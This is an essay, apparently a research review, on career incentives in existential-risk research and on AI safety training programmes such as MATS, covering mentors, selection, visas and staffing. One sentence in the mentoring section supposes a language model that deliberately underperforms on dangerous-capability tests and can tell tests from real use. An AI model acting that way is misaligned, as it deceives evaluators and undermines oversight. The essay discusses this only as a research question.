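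Cold searches often work well, and Currie does not object to them in general. He thinks existential risk is a special case because of its epistemic situation, meaning the obstacles to knowledge in the subject and the resources available for overcoming them.

One obstacle is that some of the events are unprecedented. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions leave traces in rock, so geologists can estimate how often they happen, but there is no such record for an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI. The systems involved are also hard to isolate. In Currie's example, an extreme solar flare would kill the roughly half a million people in the air, knock out satellites and temporarily strip away the ozone layer. Each of those effects would disturb trade, transport, health and politics, and the disturbances would affect one another. Researchers also don't know whether they have listed the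 right dangers. Currie observes that when people know this little about a subject, a wide search may be no riskier than a narrow one.

The field also has to work in public view. Its researchers will get many things wrong, and officials may overreact to an early warning or stop listening after several false ones. Scientists who build a new technology have reasons to keep quiet about its dangers, because funders and recruits can quickly abandon a subject that starts to look illegitimate.

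Currie compares existential risk studies with conservation biology, which the biologist Michael Soulé described in 1985 as a crisis discipline. Conservation biologists come from many specialisms, share a goal, and sometimes have to give advice before they are comfortable with the evidence. Currie also draws on palaeontology and archaeology, where researchers learn about the past from scarce remains. He credits much of their success to speculation, because a story about how something might have happened often suggests a test that nobody had thought of.

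Research on existential risk needs hot searches, but academic rewards favour cold ones. Currie says that a scientific community is well-adapted to the extent that its incentives promote the research outcomes people want, given its epistemic situation. Scientists adapt to whatever rewards they find, so he asks whether those rewards suit the problem. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had earlier described a "well-ordered" science, which chooses worthwhile questions by weighing their value against the resources needed to answer them. A government could meet that standard by making existential risk a funding priority and still get timid research if ordinary disciplinary panels judged the proposals.

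Currie offers few remedies. He mentions American grants for exploratory research and the journal *PLOS ONE*, which publishes any study that reviewers find methodologically sound, whether or not the result is exciting. He also warns that experiments with funding put scientists' livelihoods at risk, so anyone who runs one should provide a safety net.

In *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, Mike Schneider (2020) doubts that Currie's account of creativity applies as widely as it seems to. He draws on the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who complained in 2018 that theoretical physics had stalled partly because physicists kept guessing at new theories and took too little notice of what the established ones had taught them. If Rovelli is right, a community can make many distant jumps and still be unhealthy. Schneider concludes that nobody yet understands well how creativity, conservatism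 and healthy inquiry are related.

The objection reveals a gap in Currie's account, which he partly admits. His definition measures how far researchers jump, and he acknowledges that it does not obviously distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one. A field that rewarded distance alone would fund many bad ideas about existential risk. His diagnosis of academic careers can still hold, because the crop scientist's question about sunless harvests is sensible and the obstacles to pursuing it are real. But making research "hotter" is too simple a goal for a funder.

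Currie's case is also weaker for some risks than for others. Asteroid risk can be studied through patient, cumulative work, and so can parts of less familiar problems. The crop scientist could measure yields at very low light and publish the results as ordinary plant science. She would find it harder to get credit for combining those yields with work on soot, trade and rationing, which is the part a government would need to decide what to do.

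### How cautious research groups multiply

Caution can also spread without anyone choosing it. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) treats research groups as a population that evolves. Successful groups place their students in jobs, and those students start their own groups and tend to work the way their supervisors did.

O'Connor's simulation has 100 groups, each equally likely at the start to be cautious or risk-taking. A cautious group's project succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit. Depending on the settings, between about a quarter and a half of risk-taking groups never succeed, and the best succeed at most 38% of the time, but a success earns them between 2 and 20 units. After each round of projects, the oldest group in a random sample closes, and the group with the most accumulated credit in another random sample founds a successor. She ran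 each combination of settings 1,000 times, with 1,000 rounds in each run.

In one set of runs of O'Connor's model, risk-taking groups took over as often as cautious ones, despite lower average results. With a success worth 10 units, they could expect about 0.5 units a round, against 0.8 for cautious groups. Risk-takers' results vary more, so the few groups at the very top, which are the ones that place students, tend to be risk-takers. Larger samples, which make the competition tougher, made risk-takers more likely to win. O'Connor found that selection between groups can therefore make science less cautious. Stanford and Currie both suppose that competition for jobs makes it more cautious, and that may be true of what individual scientists choose. O'Connor warns that her model leaves out young researchers' need to publish something quickly to get a job.

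The result depends heavily on whether students can repeat their supervisor's success. A student of someone who models household budgets can build another such model, but a student of Einstein cannot count on making a discovery on the scale of relativity. When O'Connor gave the students of risk-takers a new, randomly drawn chance of success, cautious groups tended to dominate. The more reliably students inherited a high success rate, the more often risk-takers dominated.

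An example with invented numbers (not O'Connor's) shows why this matters so much. Suppose there are 1,000 cautious groups and 1,000 risky ones, and that in each generation a cautious group leaves 0.54 successor groups on average and a risky group leaves 0.30. After one generation there are 540 cautious groups and 300 risky ones, so the risky share has fallen from 50% to 36%. It falls to 24% after two generations and to about 15% after three, when 157 cautious groups and 27 risky ones remain.

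Now suppose that the risky groups still leave 0.30 successors each on average, but a tenth of them are stars that leave 2.1 each and the rest leave 0.1. If training with a star gives students no advantage, only a tenth of each new generation are stars and the risky share still falls to 15%. If the students of stars are always stars themselves, the 100 original stars have about 926 descendants after three generations, and risky groups make up about 85% of the total.

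If O'Connor's mechanism operates in real universities, pioneers of existential risk studies who leave behind teachable methods should have more academic descendants than those who leave behind only striking arguments. A supervisor can give a student a computer model of crops under a darkened sky to extend to another crop or continent, but a new idea about what makes a catastrophe existential, like Bostrom's, is much harder to hand on. O'Connor presents her own model as a demonstration of how conservatism could spread and does not claim that it has done so in any actual field.

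### When credit rewards a maverick

A funder might try to correct this by giving more credit for bold work. Remco Heesen's *The credit incentive to be a maverick* examines whether that would produce a good mixture of bold and cautious scientists. In his model, a scientist picks projects by trading off the probability of success, p, the impact of a success, c, and the speed at which she finishes projects, λ. Projects with more impact or a better chance of success take longer. If credit is proportional to impact, her expected credit per year is p × c × λ.

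In another invented example, a safe project has an 80% chance of success, earns one unit of credit and takes two years, so it earns 0.4 units a year on average. An ambitious project has a 10% chance of success, earns ten units and takes four years. Its expected credit is higher per attempt (1.0 units against 0.8) but lower per year (0.25 against 0.4). A scientist who could finish the ambitious project in two years would average 0.5 units a year from it, and so would earn more credit as a maverick.

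Heesen proves that, under fairly general assumptions, each scientist has exactly one combination of risk and impact that earns her the most credit, and that it depends on her own estimate of what she does well. He calls this a predisposition and cites evidence that scientists' productivity, and their chance of producing a highly cited paper, are fairly steady over a career. The pursuit of credit therefore sorts scientists into mavericks and safe workers according to their abilities. Nothing ensures that the number of people with a talent for bold work matches the number a field needs, so a good mixture would be a coincidence.

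Extra rewards for high impact change behaviour. Heesen compares two imaginary scientists, one of whom does best by aiming for an impact of 0.38 and the other for 0.52. If credit rises with the square of impact, their best choices become 0.53 and 0.64. Both become bolder, but people with the same predisposition always move together, so if 70% of a community share one predisposition and 30% share another, no such scheme will produce 40% safe workers and 60% mavericks. The philosopher Michael Strevens has argued that credit in proportion to impact gets scientists to spread themselves well across different problems, and a bonus for bold work might disturb that.

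Heesen leaves open whether predispositions form at birth, in childhood or during professional training. Whenever they form, a field that cannot get the mixture of predispositions it wants through rewards may have to recruit different people. His model probably understates the pressure to be cautious early in a career, because his scientists care only about their average credit over time. The crop scientist on a three-year contract would have nothing to show for a four-year project when she applied for her next job, however good the project was.

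The philosopher Hugh Desmond objects to the assumption that scientists are driven by credit. He argues that it cannot explain why they trust one another's assertions by default, and that science policy should not focus only on incentives. Heesen grants that real scientists have goals other than credit. If the crop scientist cares enough about famine, she may accept a worse career, and a field that attracts people like her will be less cautious than any of these models predict.

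Currie, O'Connor and Heesen discussed their work at the same Cambridge workshop, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk hosted and paid for. The web page *Creativity in Science* lists their three papers in a single journal issue, with an introduction by Currie. They share a way of thinking about science, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. They also disagree on important points. O'Connor's result on competition contradicts part of Currie's list, and Heesen doubts that rewards can fix the mixture. Currie framed existential risk as a question about scientific method, which reviewers in his own discipline could judge.

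### What AI and biotechnology researchers said

None of these models draws on what scientists say about their own choices. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers and technologists, about half of them in AI and half in biotechnology, for 30 to 80 minutes each. More than a third were at the top of their fields, and four fifths worked in the United States. The interviews were mainly about how to govern dangerous research, so they give only indirect evidence about careers.

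The interviewees saw incentives, especially money, as the main influence on research. Several said that technical work pays best, so the best problem-solvers choose it over political problems. One described people with technical skills who moved to Washington because they were interested in policy, then returned to research in California for the salary. If this is common, a university that fixed all its academic incentives would still lose people to industry.

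Most of the interviewees thought well of academic incentives. One argued that scientists follow safety rules because they would otherwise lose their funding. When pressed on how to make AI development safer, a senior academic who also worked in industry eventually suggested regulating the big technology companies and did not propose any change to universities. These views are weaker evidence against Currie than they first appear, because the interviewees were talking about whether scientists behave responsibly, while he is concerned with which questions they choose. People who have reached the top of a system are also likely to judge it more kindly than people who left.

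Other remarks fit his account better. One interviewee said that predicting what a DNA molecule might do from its sequence alone would be very useful, which would help companies screen orders for dangerous genes. They said such work gets little priority because funders prefer "sexier" projects, the work may be dull, and researchers avoid problems with a long record of failure. These reasons could also put off the crop scientist's colleagues.

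Many of the researchers enjoyed technical problems and did not want to think about anything else. One senior AI researcher found policy questions "boring and distressing". Nathan and Hyams call this the engineering mindset. Better rewards for work on catastrophic risk would probably do little to attract people who feel this way, which supports Desmond's warning about relying on incentives.

### Computer science has changed more than other disciplines

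The journal received Nathan and Hyams's paper in January 2021, and what its interviewees said about AI already seems out of date. Several interviewees described the AI safety community as separate from AI researchers, with Stuart Russell as a prominent exception. One said that only a small minority took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously.

AI safety has since become a popular topic in computer science departments. The keyword search in *Mind the Gap!* found thousands of papers on it at AI conferences, where computer scientists earn much of their credit. A doctoral student no longer has to be a maverick to work on interpretability. She can send her paper to reviewers with the same training as hers and list it when she applies for a job. In Currie's terms, many researchers now start close to a part of the landscape that once took a hot search to reach.

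The change has helped AI safety work that looks like machine learning, with experiments and benchmarks, much more than other kinds. Keyword counts also include research on reliability that has little to do with catastrophe. Someone studying how governments should respond if a company loses control of an AI system still has to explain to a politics or law department why this is part of the discipline. Cautious researchers who enter a popular field will tend to choose questions close to the methods they already know.

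Part of the explanation may be that AI researchers can now run experiments on existing systems. This removes some of the difficulty Currie described, since researchers with something to test can set students problems and judge the answers. Money also helped, because AI is a large industry and few other existential risks are linked to one.

There is little sign that other disciplines or risks have shared in this. Climate change and pandemics have large research communities that offer ordinary careers, but a climate scientist can do well without ever studying the collapse of civilisation. Nuclear war did not have its own cluster in the literature that Jehn and colleagues mapped. The crop scientist would find most of her potential colleagues at ALLFED and a few specialised institutes, and probably none in her own department.

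## Training programmes and the shortage of mentors

The AI safety field has set up its own training programmes, largely outside universities. A computer science student interested in the subject can take an introductory course, join a part-time project, win a fellowship and then look for a job, without having to persuade a professor that the topic is respectable. A crop scientist has no comparable route. MATS now admits fellows on seven tracks. Six deal with AI or with building the field around it, and MATS added the seventh, biosecurity, only in autumn 2026.

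The number of people who can follow this route depends on how many researchers can supervise them. There is fairly good evidence that employers lack experienced staff to manage new recruits. MATS, however, has had more would-be mentors than it could use.

### From a first course to a first job

Many people meet the subject through a student group at their university. Kairos, which supports such groups, had only three employees until spring 2026. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's publications on hiring, the groups nevertheless reach huge numbers of promising students. Introductory courses, such as BlueDot's online ones, then teach the main arguments. Schemes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp let people try research by working on a mentor's project for a few hours a week, usually unpaid and alongside a degree or a job. The most sought-after step is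 a full-time fellowship. Afterwards a fellow may find a job, a grant for independent research or another fellowship, but some find nothing.

The review's author expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of their applicants. The author, who had been around the field for only four months, warns that much of the evidence comes from MATS and a few other organisations that publish a lot.

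MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 57 mentors supervised 98 fellows, and its *Summer 2026* gives 100 mentors and 120 fellows. MATS counted 1,454 completed applications for the first cohort and 2,210 for the second. Transformer describes a roughly twentyfold rise in applications over three years, but most of that rise must have come before summer 2024, because the number has less than doubled since then.

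MATS pays well for a training programme. Fellows starting in January 2027 will receive $19,200 for about twelve weeks, plus $24,000 for computing, travel, housing and food. In summer 2026 MATS offered $15,000 and $12,000. Most fellows work in Berkeley and some in London. They can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who did. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, run fellowships with their own staff as mentors.

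MATS is also unusual in publishing what happens to its fellows. By its latest count, 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its earlier figure was 80% of those who finished before 2025, including more than 200 people at companies, government bodies and non-profits such as Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. The fall may mean that recent fellows have found it harder to get work in the field, or just that they have had less time to do so. About 40% of the fellows who finished before 2026 did so in 2025. If the share among earlier fellows stayed at 80%, the share among those who finished in 2025 would be about two thirds (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 67.5 = 75).

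These are MATS's own figures, and they may be generous. In a MATS survey after the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors thought that 41% of their fellows could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year and that 16% could found a new organisation. Growth in the number of jobs could explain part of the gap between 41% and the later 75% or 80%. So could a loose definition of working in the field, for example one that includes people who do research on their own with a short grant.

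A 75% retention rate can't hold for fellowships in general, at least not in 2026. If 75% of that year's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows stayed in AI safety, the field would gain 1,500 to 1,900 people, when the usual estimate of its whole size in 2025 was 1,100. That estimate is probably too low, and some people complete two or three fellowships and are counted more than once. Even so, many of the 2026 fellows will presumably not find work in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives reasons to expect lower retention from programmes that are short or remote, or that admit people less committed to the cause.

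### What a mentor provides

Fellows at MATS can expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, which is as little as twelve hours over twelve weeks, with messages in between. Those hours matter because the mentor helps to choose the problem. Suppose a fellow wants to know whether a language model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. She could spend six weeks comparing its scores under different instructions. A good mentor would ask at the first meeting whether the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, because if it can't, equal scores would prove very little.

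People in the field talk about "research taste", which John Teichman of MATS describes as the ability to pick promising directions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, calls it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate. A course can teach people to train a model, but they seem to develop research taste mostly by having an experienced researcher reject their ideas and explain why.

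According to Teichman's interviewees, employers are short of people who can give this kind of guidance. An experienced researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organisation with money to hire may have nobody to manage the new staff. It therefore looks for people who can choose their own problems and contribute at once, most of whom have already had good supervision. Hiring the wrong person is a serious problem because a struggling recruit takes up supervisors' time, which is the scarcest resource.

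Fellowships let employers see how a candidate works over several months. Some interviewees thought that even three months was too short, because a fellow who does well with a mentor's close attention can look much like one who would do well alone. Others wanted four-week trials used purely for assessment, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

### Are mentors really scarce?

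MATS, at least, has not had trouble finding mentors for its fellows. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to take 80. In summer 2025, 115 people applied and 57 became mentors. MATS has advisers rate prospective mentors, and it set the cut-offs at 5 and 7 out of 10 partly to match the number of fellows it could accept. Some of the researchers it turned away may have been poor mentors, but it is unlikely that all of them were, and MATS could probably have trained more people with more money and office space.

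The surplus is compatible with what employers told Teichman, because mentoring a fellow takes much less work than managing an employee. A researcher could happily mentor two fellows every summer and still refuse to manage another colleague. If she gives each fellow an hour a week, she spends perhaps thirty hours on them over the summer, including preparation. If she hires two juniors, she has to find work for them, check it, and deal with their problems for years. She may also gain more from the fellows. In MATS's winter 2023–24 survey, the benefits mentors reported most often were helping new researchers, learning to mentor, and progress in AI safety and on their own projects.

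The shortage of supervisors therefore seems to cause the most difficulty when people leave a fellowship and look for a job. More fellowships would not directly relieve the shortage, and could make it harder for fellows to find work, since more of them would compete for the same few posts.

Other obstacles have little to do with supervision. Teichman's interviewees at some large organisations had the capacity to take on more people but could not get the posts approved. AI companies tend to assign engineers they already employ to build safety measures into products. In governance, many technically strong candidates do not know which agencies exist or how Congress makes a law, and employers want people who have worked inside government. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also cites an analysis of AI company jobs listed on one careers site. Nearly half of them required information security skills,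 which very few programmes teach.

AI tools are making matters worse for beginners. Interviewees told Teichman that senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI, while juniors often accept it and others have to rewrite it. They expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out other people's experiments to fall within two to five years. Most technical organisations still prefer researchers who can quickly run experiments within an established programme, but a majority expected people who can start a new line of research to become more valuable within two years. Fellowships mostly teach newcomers to work on a mentor's programme, so they could be training people for the jobs in which demand is most likely to fall.

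Teichman presents his findings as impressions from interviews, and he had fewer interviews on governance. MATS also has an interest in showing that the field needs better training. A reader who asked how well the 2024 edition of the report had held up was told that nobody had formally checked. The claim that juniors lack supervisors is easier to trust than the forecasts, because the interviewees had recently been trying to hire.

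### How fast can the number of mentors grow?

Fellows can go on to become mentors, so a shortage of mentors should shrink over time. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Nina Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger, published a prize-winning paper on steering a language model by altering its internal activations, and joined Anthropic. She has since mentored several cohorts at both SPAR and MATS.

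A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that each mentor takes k fellows a year and that a share f of them become mentors after d years. Each year a share δ of the existing mentors stop. The people who become mentors today were fellows d years ago, when there were fewer mentors to train them. If the number of mentors grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of exp(−g·d), so

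g = f·k·exp(−g·d) − δ

Because g appears on both sides of the equation, it is easiest to solve by trial. In this invented example, each mentor takes three fellows a year, one in ten fellows becomes a mentor after three years, and 5% of mentors leave each year. Trying g = 0.14 gives 0.3 × exp(−0.42) − 0.05 ≈ 0.147, which is slightly higher than 0.14, so g is about 0.14 to 0.15. The next table compares this with other invented cases, starting from 100 mentors.

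| Case | g | Mentors after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (k = 3, f = 0.1, d = 3, δ = 0.05) | 0.14 | 206 |
| Fellows need six years to become mentors | 0.11 | 171 |
| No mentor ever leaves | 0.18 | 242 |
| Fellows need only one year | 0.20 | 267 |
| Twice as many fellows become mentors | 0.24 | 334 |

In this model, doubling the share of fellows who become mentors does more good than cutting the delay from three years to one. That share depends heavily on whether fellows find jobs in the field, because those who leave will not become mentors. With the same number of trainees, a programme would therefore do more for the future supply of mentors by placing more of them in posts with good supervision than by rushing its best fellows into mentoring.

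The number of places per mentor has the same effect as f, since the two appear only as a product. But they may not be independent. If a mentor takes six fellows instead of three and gives each half as much time, perhaps only one in twenty becomes a mentor. The number of mentors then grows no faster than before, while twice as many people go through the programme and nearly all the extra fellows do something other than mentoring.

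The model leaves out mentors who come from outside the training system. MATS grew from 57 to 100 mentors in one year, far faster than anything in the table. Even with a delay of only one year, more than a third of all fellows would have to become mentors to sustain such growth. MATS must have recruited many people who already knew how to supervise, and a field that could attract experienced researchers from elsewhere would also not have to wait for its own fellows to mature.

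### How selectors choose among thousands

In summer 2026 MATS had over two thousand applicants for 120 places, too many for anyone to read every application with care. It used a language model to score the applications against written rubrics, and this step removed 1,187 people, more than any other. This is unusual if *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is right that people who run such programmes are generally sceptical of letting AI review CVs.

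For its experimental track, which drew the most applicants, MATS gave research skills half of the total score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. It then multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants both score 6 out of 10 for technical and soft skills. One has done average machine learning research, worth 6 out of 10, and the other has done excellent research in a distant field, worth 9. The first scores 6.0 overall and the second 5.7, because the multiplier reduces the 9 to 5.4. This rule is sensible for a twelve-week project, which leaves no time to learn a new subject, but it filters out people who might have been better researchers after two years.

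Applicants who know someone in the field also do better. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how often at least one group of mentors put an applicant on its list of people to admit. The rate was 19.6% for the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% for the rest. It was 4.4% for applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI. The referee may not be the cause, since people who have worked with a safety organisation probably know more about the subject.

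It is less clear whether such people then do better as fellows. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers the previous cohort, in which mentors gave fellows with a referee from a safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the others. After MATS accounted for reviewers' scores, knowing the type of referee did not improve its predictions of mentors' ratings. The sample was small, at 59 fellows.

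In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a 70% to 78% chance of having scored higher on the coding test than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Among those admitted, however, test scores had little correlation with mentors' later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three cohorts). MATS treats this as strong evidence against using the test to score applicants.

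The correlation between coding test scores and mentors' ratings at MATS is limited evidence about the test's value, because mentors only rated people who had been admitted. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who is best among professional basketball players, even though being tall helps enormously in becoming one. Applicants admitted with poor coding scores must usually have had other strengths, which would lower the correlation further and could even make it slightly negative. The result shows that the test does not help much in ranking people near the top, but not that MATS would do as well if it admitted people who failed the test.

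MATS can only roughly predict which applicants will do well, whatever selection criteria it uses. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the information available when fellows applied explained 8% to 34% of the variation in their ratings, depending on the cohort. The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors score four separate qualities, but MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in those scores. Many rejected applicants would probably have done about as well as many of those who were accepted.

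### Screening for agreement

One signal MATS uses to assess applicants could narrow the range of views in the field. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that summer 2026 applicants had to rank a set of AI risks and were scored from 0 to 100 on how well their ranking matched a reference ordering. The aim was to find people who are working on AI safety for the right reasons. MATS describes the score as cheap and effective, and recommends keeping it without trusting it blindly.

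An applicant who has never thought about the risks will score badly, presumably by design, but so will one who has thought about them for years and disagrees with the reference. For example, a former arms control official might rank the misuse of AI by governments first, where the reference ranks loss of control first. On a single form, the two kinds of low score look the same. If many programmes screened this way, newcomers would arrive already agreeing with the people who trained them, and their later agreement would be weak evidence that either group was right.

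Mentors also influence what fellows research. Fellows at MATS apply to a "stream", run by one or more mentors with a shared research programme, and do a project within it. The advisers who rate the mentors therefore shape the fellows' topics before anyone applies. MATS tries to counter this by consulting advisers with a range of perspectives. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, it announced that it would introduce an advisory board for choosing mentors, support more work on governance and move away from its "large interpretability dominance".

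Transformer describes a surge of trainees into mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the reasons: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the interest misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in the area. A student who chose the topic in 2023 because mentors were available could have entered the job market as an important employer was scaling back.

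Topics can persist in this way even if nobody defends them. Suppose 40% of mentors work on one topic, every mentor takes the same number of fellows, and all fellows who become mentors keep the topic they trained in. Ten years later, 40% of mentors will still work on that topic, regardless of what it has achieved. That share would change if newcomers switched topics after training or if mentors came from outside.

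### Time, money and visas

The stipend does not cover time spent applying. The first MATS form takes a few hours and includes two long answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and sometimes further questions. Applicants to the experimental track who advance take a coding assessment of three to five hours. The work test for Neel Nanda's stream takes about 12 hours, according to MATS.

If each of the 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 spent three hours on the first form, they spent about 6,600 hours on it in total. Each of the 120 fellows was entitled to an hour a week with their mentors for twelve weeks, or about 1,440 hours in total. Applicants may therefore have spent over four times as many hours on the first form alone as mentors had to spend meeting fellows.

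MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors put 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants on their lists, but only 6.2% of first-timers. Even among people who reached the mentors' review on the experimental track, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. Returning applicants may have learned a good deal since their last application, or the people who try again may mostly be those who came close. In either case, applicants with free evenings and some savings have an advantage over those with small children or two jobs, because they can more easily apply again.

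MATS asks fellows to work 40 hours a week and strongly encourages them to come in person. It can halve the hours for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities, but those who need a J-1 visa, the type MATS arranges, to work in the United States can go part-time only remotely or from Britain. London is also the fallback for people who can't get an American visa, according to the advertisement *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. But MATS gives no visa support for London, so it is most useful to people who can already enter Britain easily.

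A German and a Kenyan applicant therefore face quite different obstacles. In 2025, when MATS fellows came on other types of visa, MATS told applicants that people from countries in the American visa waiver programme could get clearance in three days, and that others might wait much longer. About half of all fellows come from abroad, but the visa system probably influences which foreigners come. In a comment on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, one reader complained that "talent" usually means people in the United States and Europe, and that the few openings for applicants from anywhere are for technical people.

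Governance work is even harder to enter from abroad. Fellows who want to influence American policy have to spend much of their time in Washington, those interested in European policy have to be in Brussels, and some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance.

### Research managers and group supervision

Programmes have tried several ways to make mentors' time go further. In the winter of 2022–23, MATS introduced staff to support its fellows, and said at the time that this was partly to supplement what mentors could offer. These staff, now called research managers, meet weekly with most fellows and mentors, help with research strategy, resolve problems that have stalled projects, and track progress.

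The only numbers on their effect come from the survey of winter 2023–24. The median mentor valued the help at $3,000, reported getting 10% more done and gained four productive hours. These are mentors' own guesses, with no comparison group. If the four hours are a total for the programme, a mentor who meets two fellows for an hour a week over ten weeks has saved a fifth of her meeting time. If she spent all of it on extra fellows, k in the model would rise from 3 to 3.6 and, with the other inputs unchanged, the number of mentors would grow at a rate of about 0.17 a year instead of 0.14. That gain is useful, but the lack of jobs could easily cancel it.

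Alumni give research managers less credit than mentors do. In a MATS survey with 123 replies, 13 people attributed the programme's effect on them to one-to-one support from its staff, while 32 named greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. CVs, connections and references together were mentioned more often than skill. Fellowships partly provide evidence that employers can recognise, and a well-known mentor can supply that more easily than a research manager. People who reply to such surveys tend to be those who did well.

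Good research managers are scarce too. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, they are especially hard to find among senior staff, although good managers need not be great researchers. Many people who would be better at managing research than doing it probably never consider management, because nearly every programme they apply to selects and praises researchers.

Nanda's stream uses a different method. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), posted to the mathematicians' mailing list DMANET, describes a five-week online phase for about 32 people, from whom he chooses a smaller group for the full programme. Candidates get some training even if they go no further, and he can watch them work before he commits a summer to them. This is close to what some employers asked Teichman for. But participants spend five weeks on it, and those who are not chosen leave without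 the reference that many alumni value. Nanda has mentored an unusual number of people who went on to AI companies, but he also attracts very strong applicants, so we can't tell from his record how well the format would work for someone else.

### Reaching people whom the programmes miss

Training programmes could lose fewer strong candidates by referring them to each other. In summer 2026, mentors at MATS wanted 189 applicants, offered places to 126 and left 63 on a waiting list. Meanwhile, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that a number of fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though they reject nearly everyone who applies. It suggests that programmes let strong candidates go straight to the interview stage of a similar one, or share a database of them. Programmes look for different things, so not all 63 would have suited another fellowship. But they had already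 passed several rounds of review, and referring them would require no new mentors.

Programmes can also advertise more widely. In 2023 MATS promoted its summer programme on Twitter and on Rob Miles's video channels, and expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result. It also advertised more to AI safety student groups, which would tend to bring in people like those already in the field. In its announcement for the winter 2027 cohort, MATS explicitly invites people whom the usual routes might overlook, including technical researchers with no experience of machine learning and policy professionals. That cohort has not started yet, so nobody knows whether the invitation changed who got in.

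Programmes outside the United States and Britain, and remote ones, avoid most of the visa problem. But there is little published evidence on what becomes of their participants, and the review lists remote programmes among those expected to have lower retention. Someone who completes an excellent project in Nairobi may be far from any organisation that could employ her. A regional programme might do better to arrange work with a local university or ministry than to prepare people to apply to Berkeley.

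There is similarly little evidence on mentoring schemes for women and other under-represented groups. The closest evidence is the rise in women's share of MATS applicants over four cohorts, but MATS can't tell whether its own efforts or a change in the pool of interested people caused it.

The same records show that 77 women passed the mentors' bar over those four cohorts. If women had passed at the same rate as men, about 81 would have passed, or one more per cohort. If women had made up half of the men and women who applied, and had passed at their actual rate, about 131 would have passed. The extra applicants might have been weaker on average, which would make the gain smaller. Even so, a women's scheme that coaches people through the application is likely to achieve much less than one that gets them interested in the first place, perhaps years earlier and in subjects other than computer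 science.

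## Experienced professionals and newcomers

AI safety training programmes mostly recruit young researchers, and people in the field disagree about whether this is a mistake. Some think the field has plenty of bright recruits but too few people who have run an organisation, managed staff, taken a law through a ministry or directed a laboratory. Others reply that the problems are so new that a long career elsewhere teaches little about them, and that people in their twenties learn quickly and have less to unlearn. Much depends on the job, since the candidates for finance director are different from the candidates for research on whether a language model is hiding its abilities.

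### The complaint that the field is too young

In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, answered a survey that asked them to name up to three kinds of work that deserved significantly more resources. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between the United States and China. Only 15% named technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. The popular choices mostly involve dealing with governments and companies, which few recent graduates know much about.

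In memos for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, rather than of money, now holds AI safety back. One survey respondent thought it much more important to recruit experienced people, who could lead organisations and bring in their own contacts, than more juniors. A critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a set of ideas that, in his view, accounted for maybe 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

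Two professionals trying to move into AI safety interviewed people who hire for non-research jobs in operations, organisation-building and research management. The first round produced eight sets of answers, two from the same person, mostly from organisations that work on governance or field-building. Without being prompted, participants said the field was short of people who understood how businesses and governments work. One said their colleagues were much younger on average than in any other sector they had worked in.

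The participants also gave examples of the problems this causes. One had joined a six-year-old organisation with no written record of how it had made decisions, and had to reconstruct its history by talking to former staff. Another described operations teams whose members had no background in operations and whose work needed correcting. Some researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty and were learning to manage from courses and AI tools.

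*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also describes senior operations staff, such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff, as particularly scarce. One such vacancy can prevent an organisation from hiring several researchers, because nobody has time to recruit, pay and organise them. Employers often have to choose between junior candidates who care about the mission and senior ones who don't. They can usually recruit finance and legal staff from outside the AI safety community, so the dispute is mainly about jobs such as running a programme or managing researchers.

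The leader of a small, established research organisation told the interviewers that this problem was not among their main worries, because they had filled their last operations post through a recommendation. The interviewers had also expected to find a shortage before they began, and they note that conversations tend to be livelier when there is a gap to discuss. Their interviews are good evidence that some organisations struggle, but they can't show how many do.

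### Why outside experience may transfer badly

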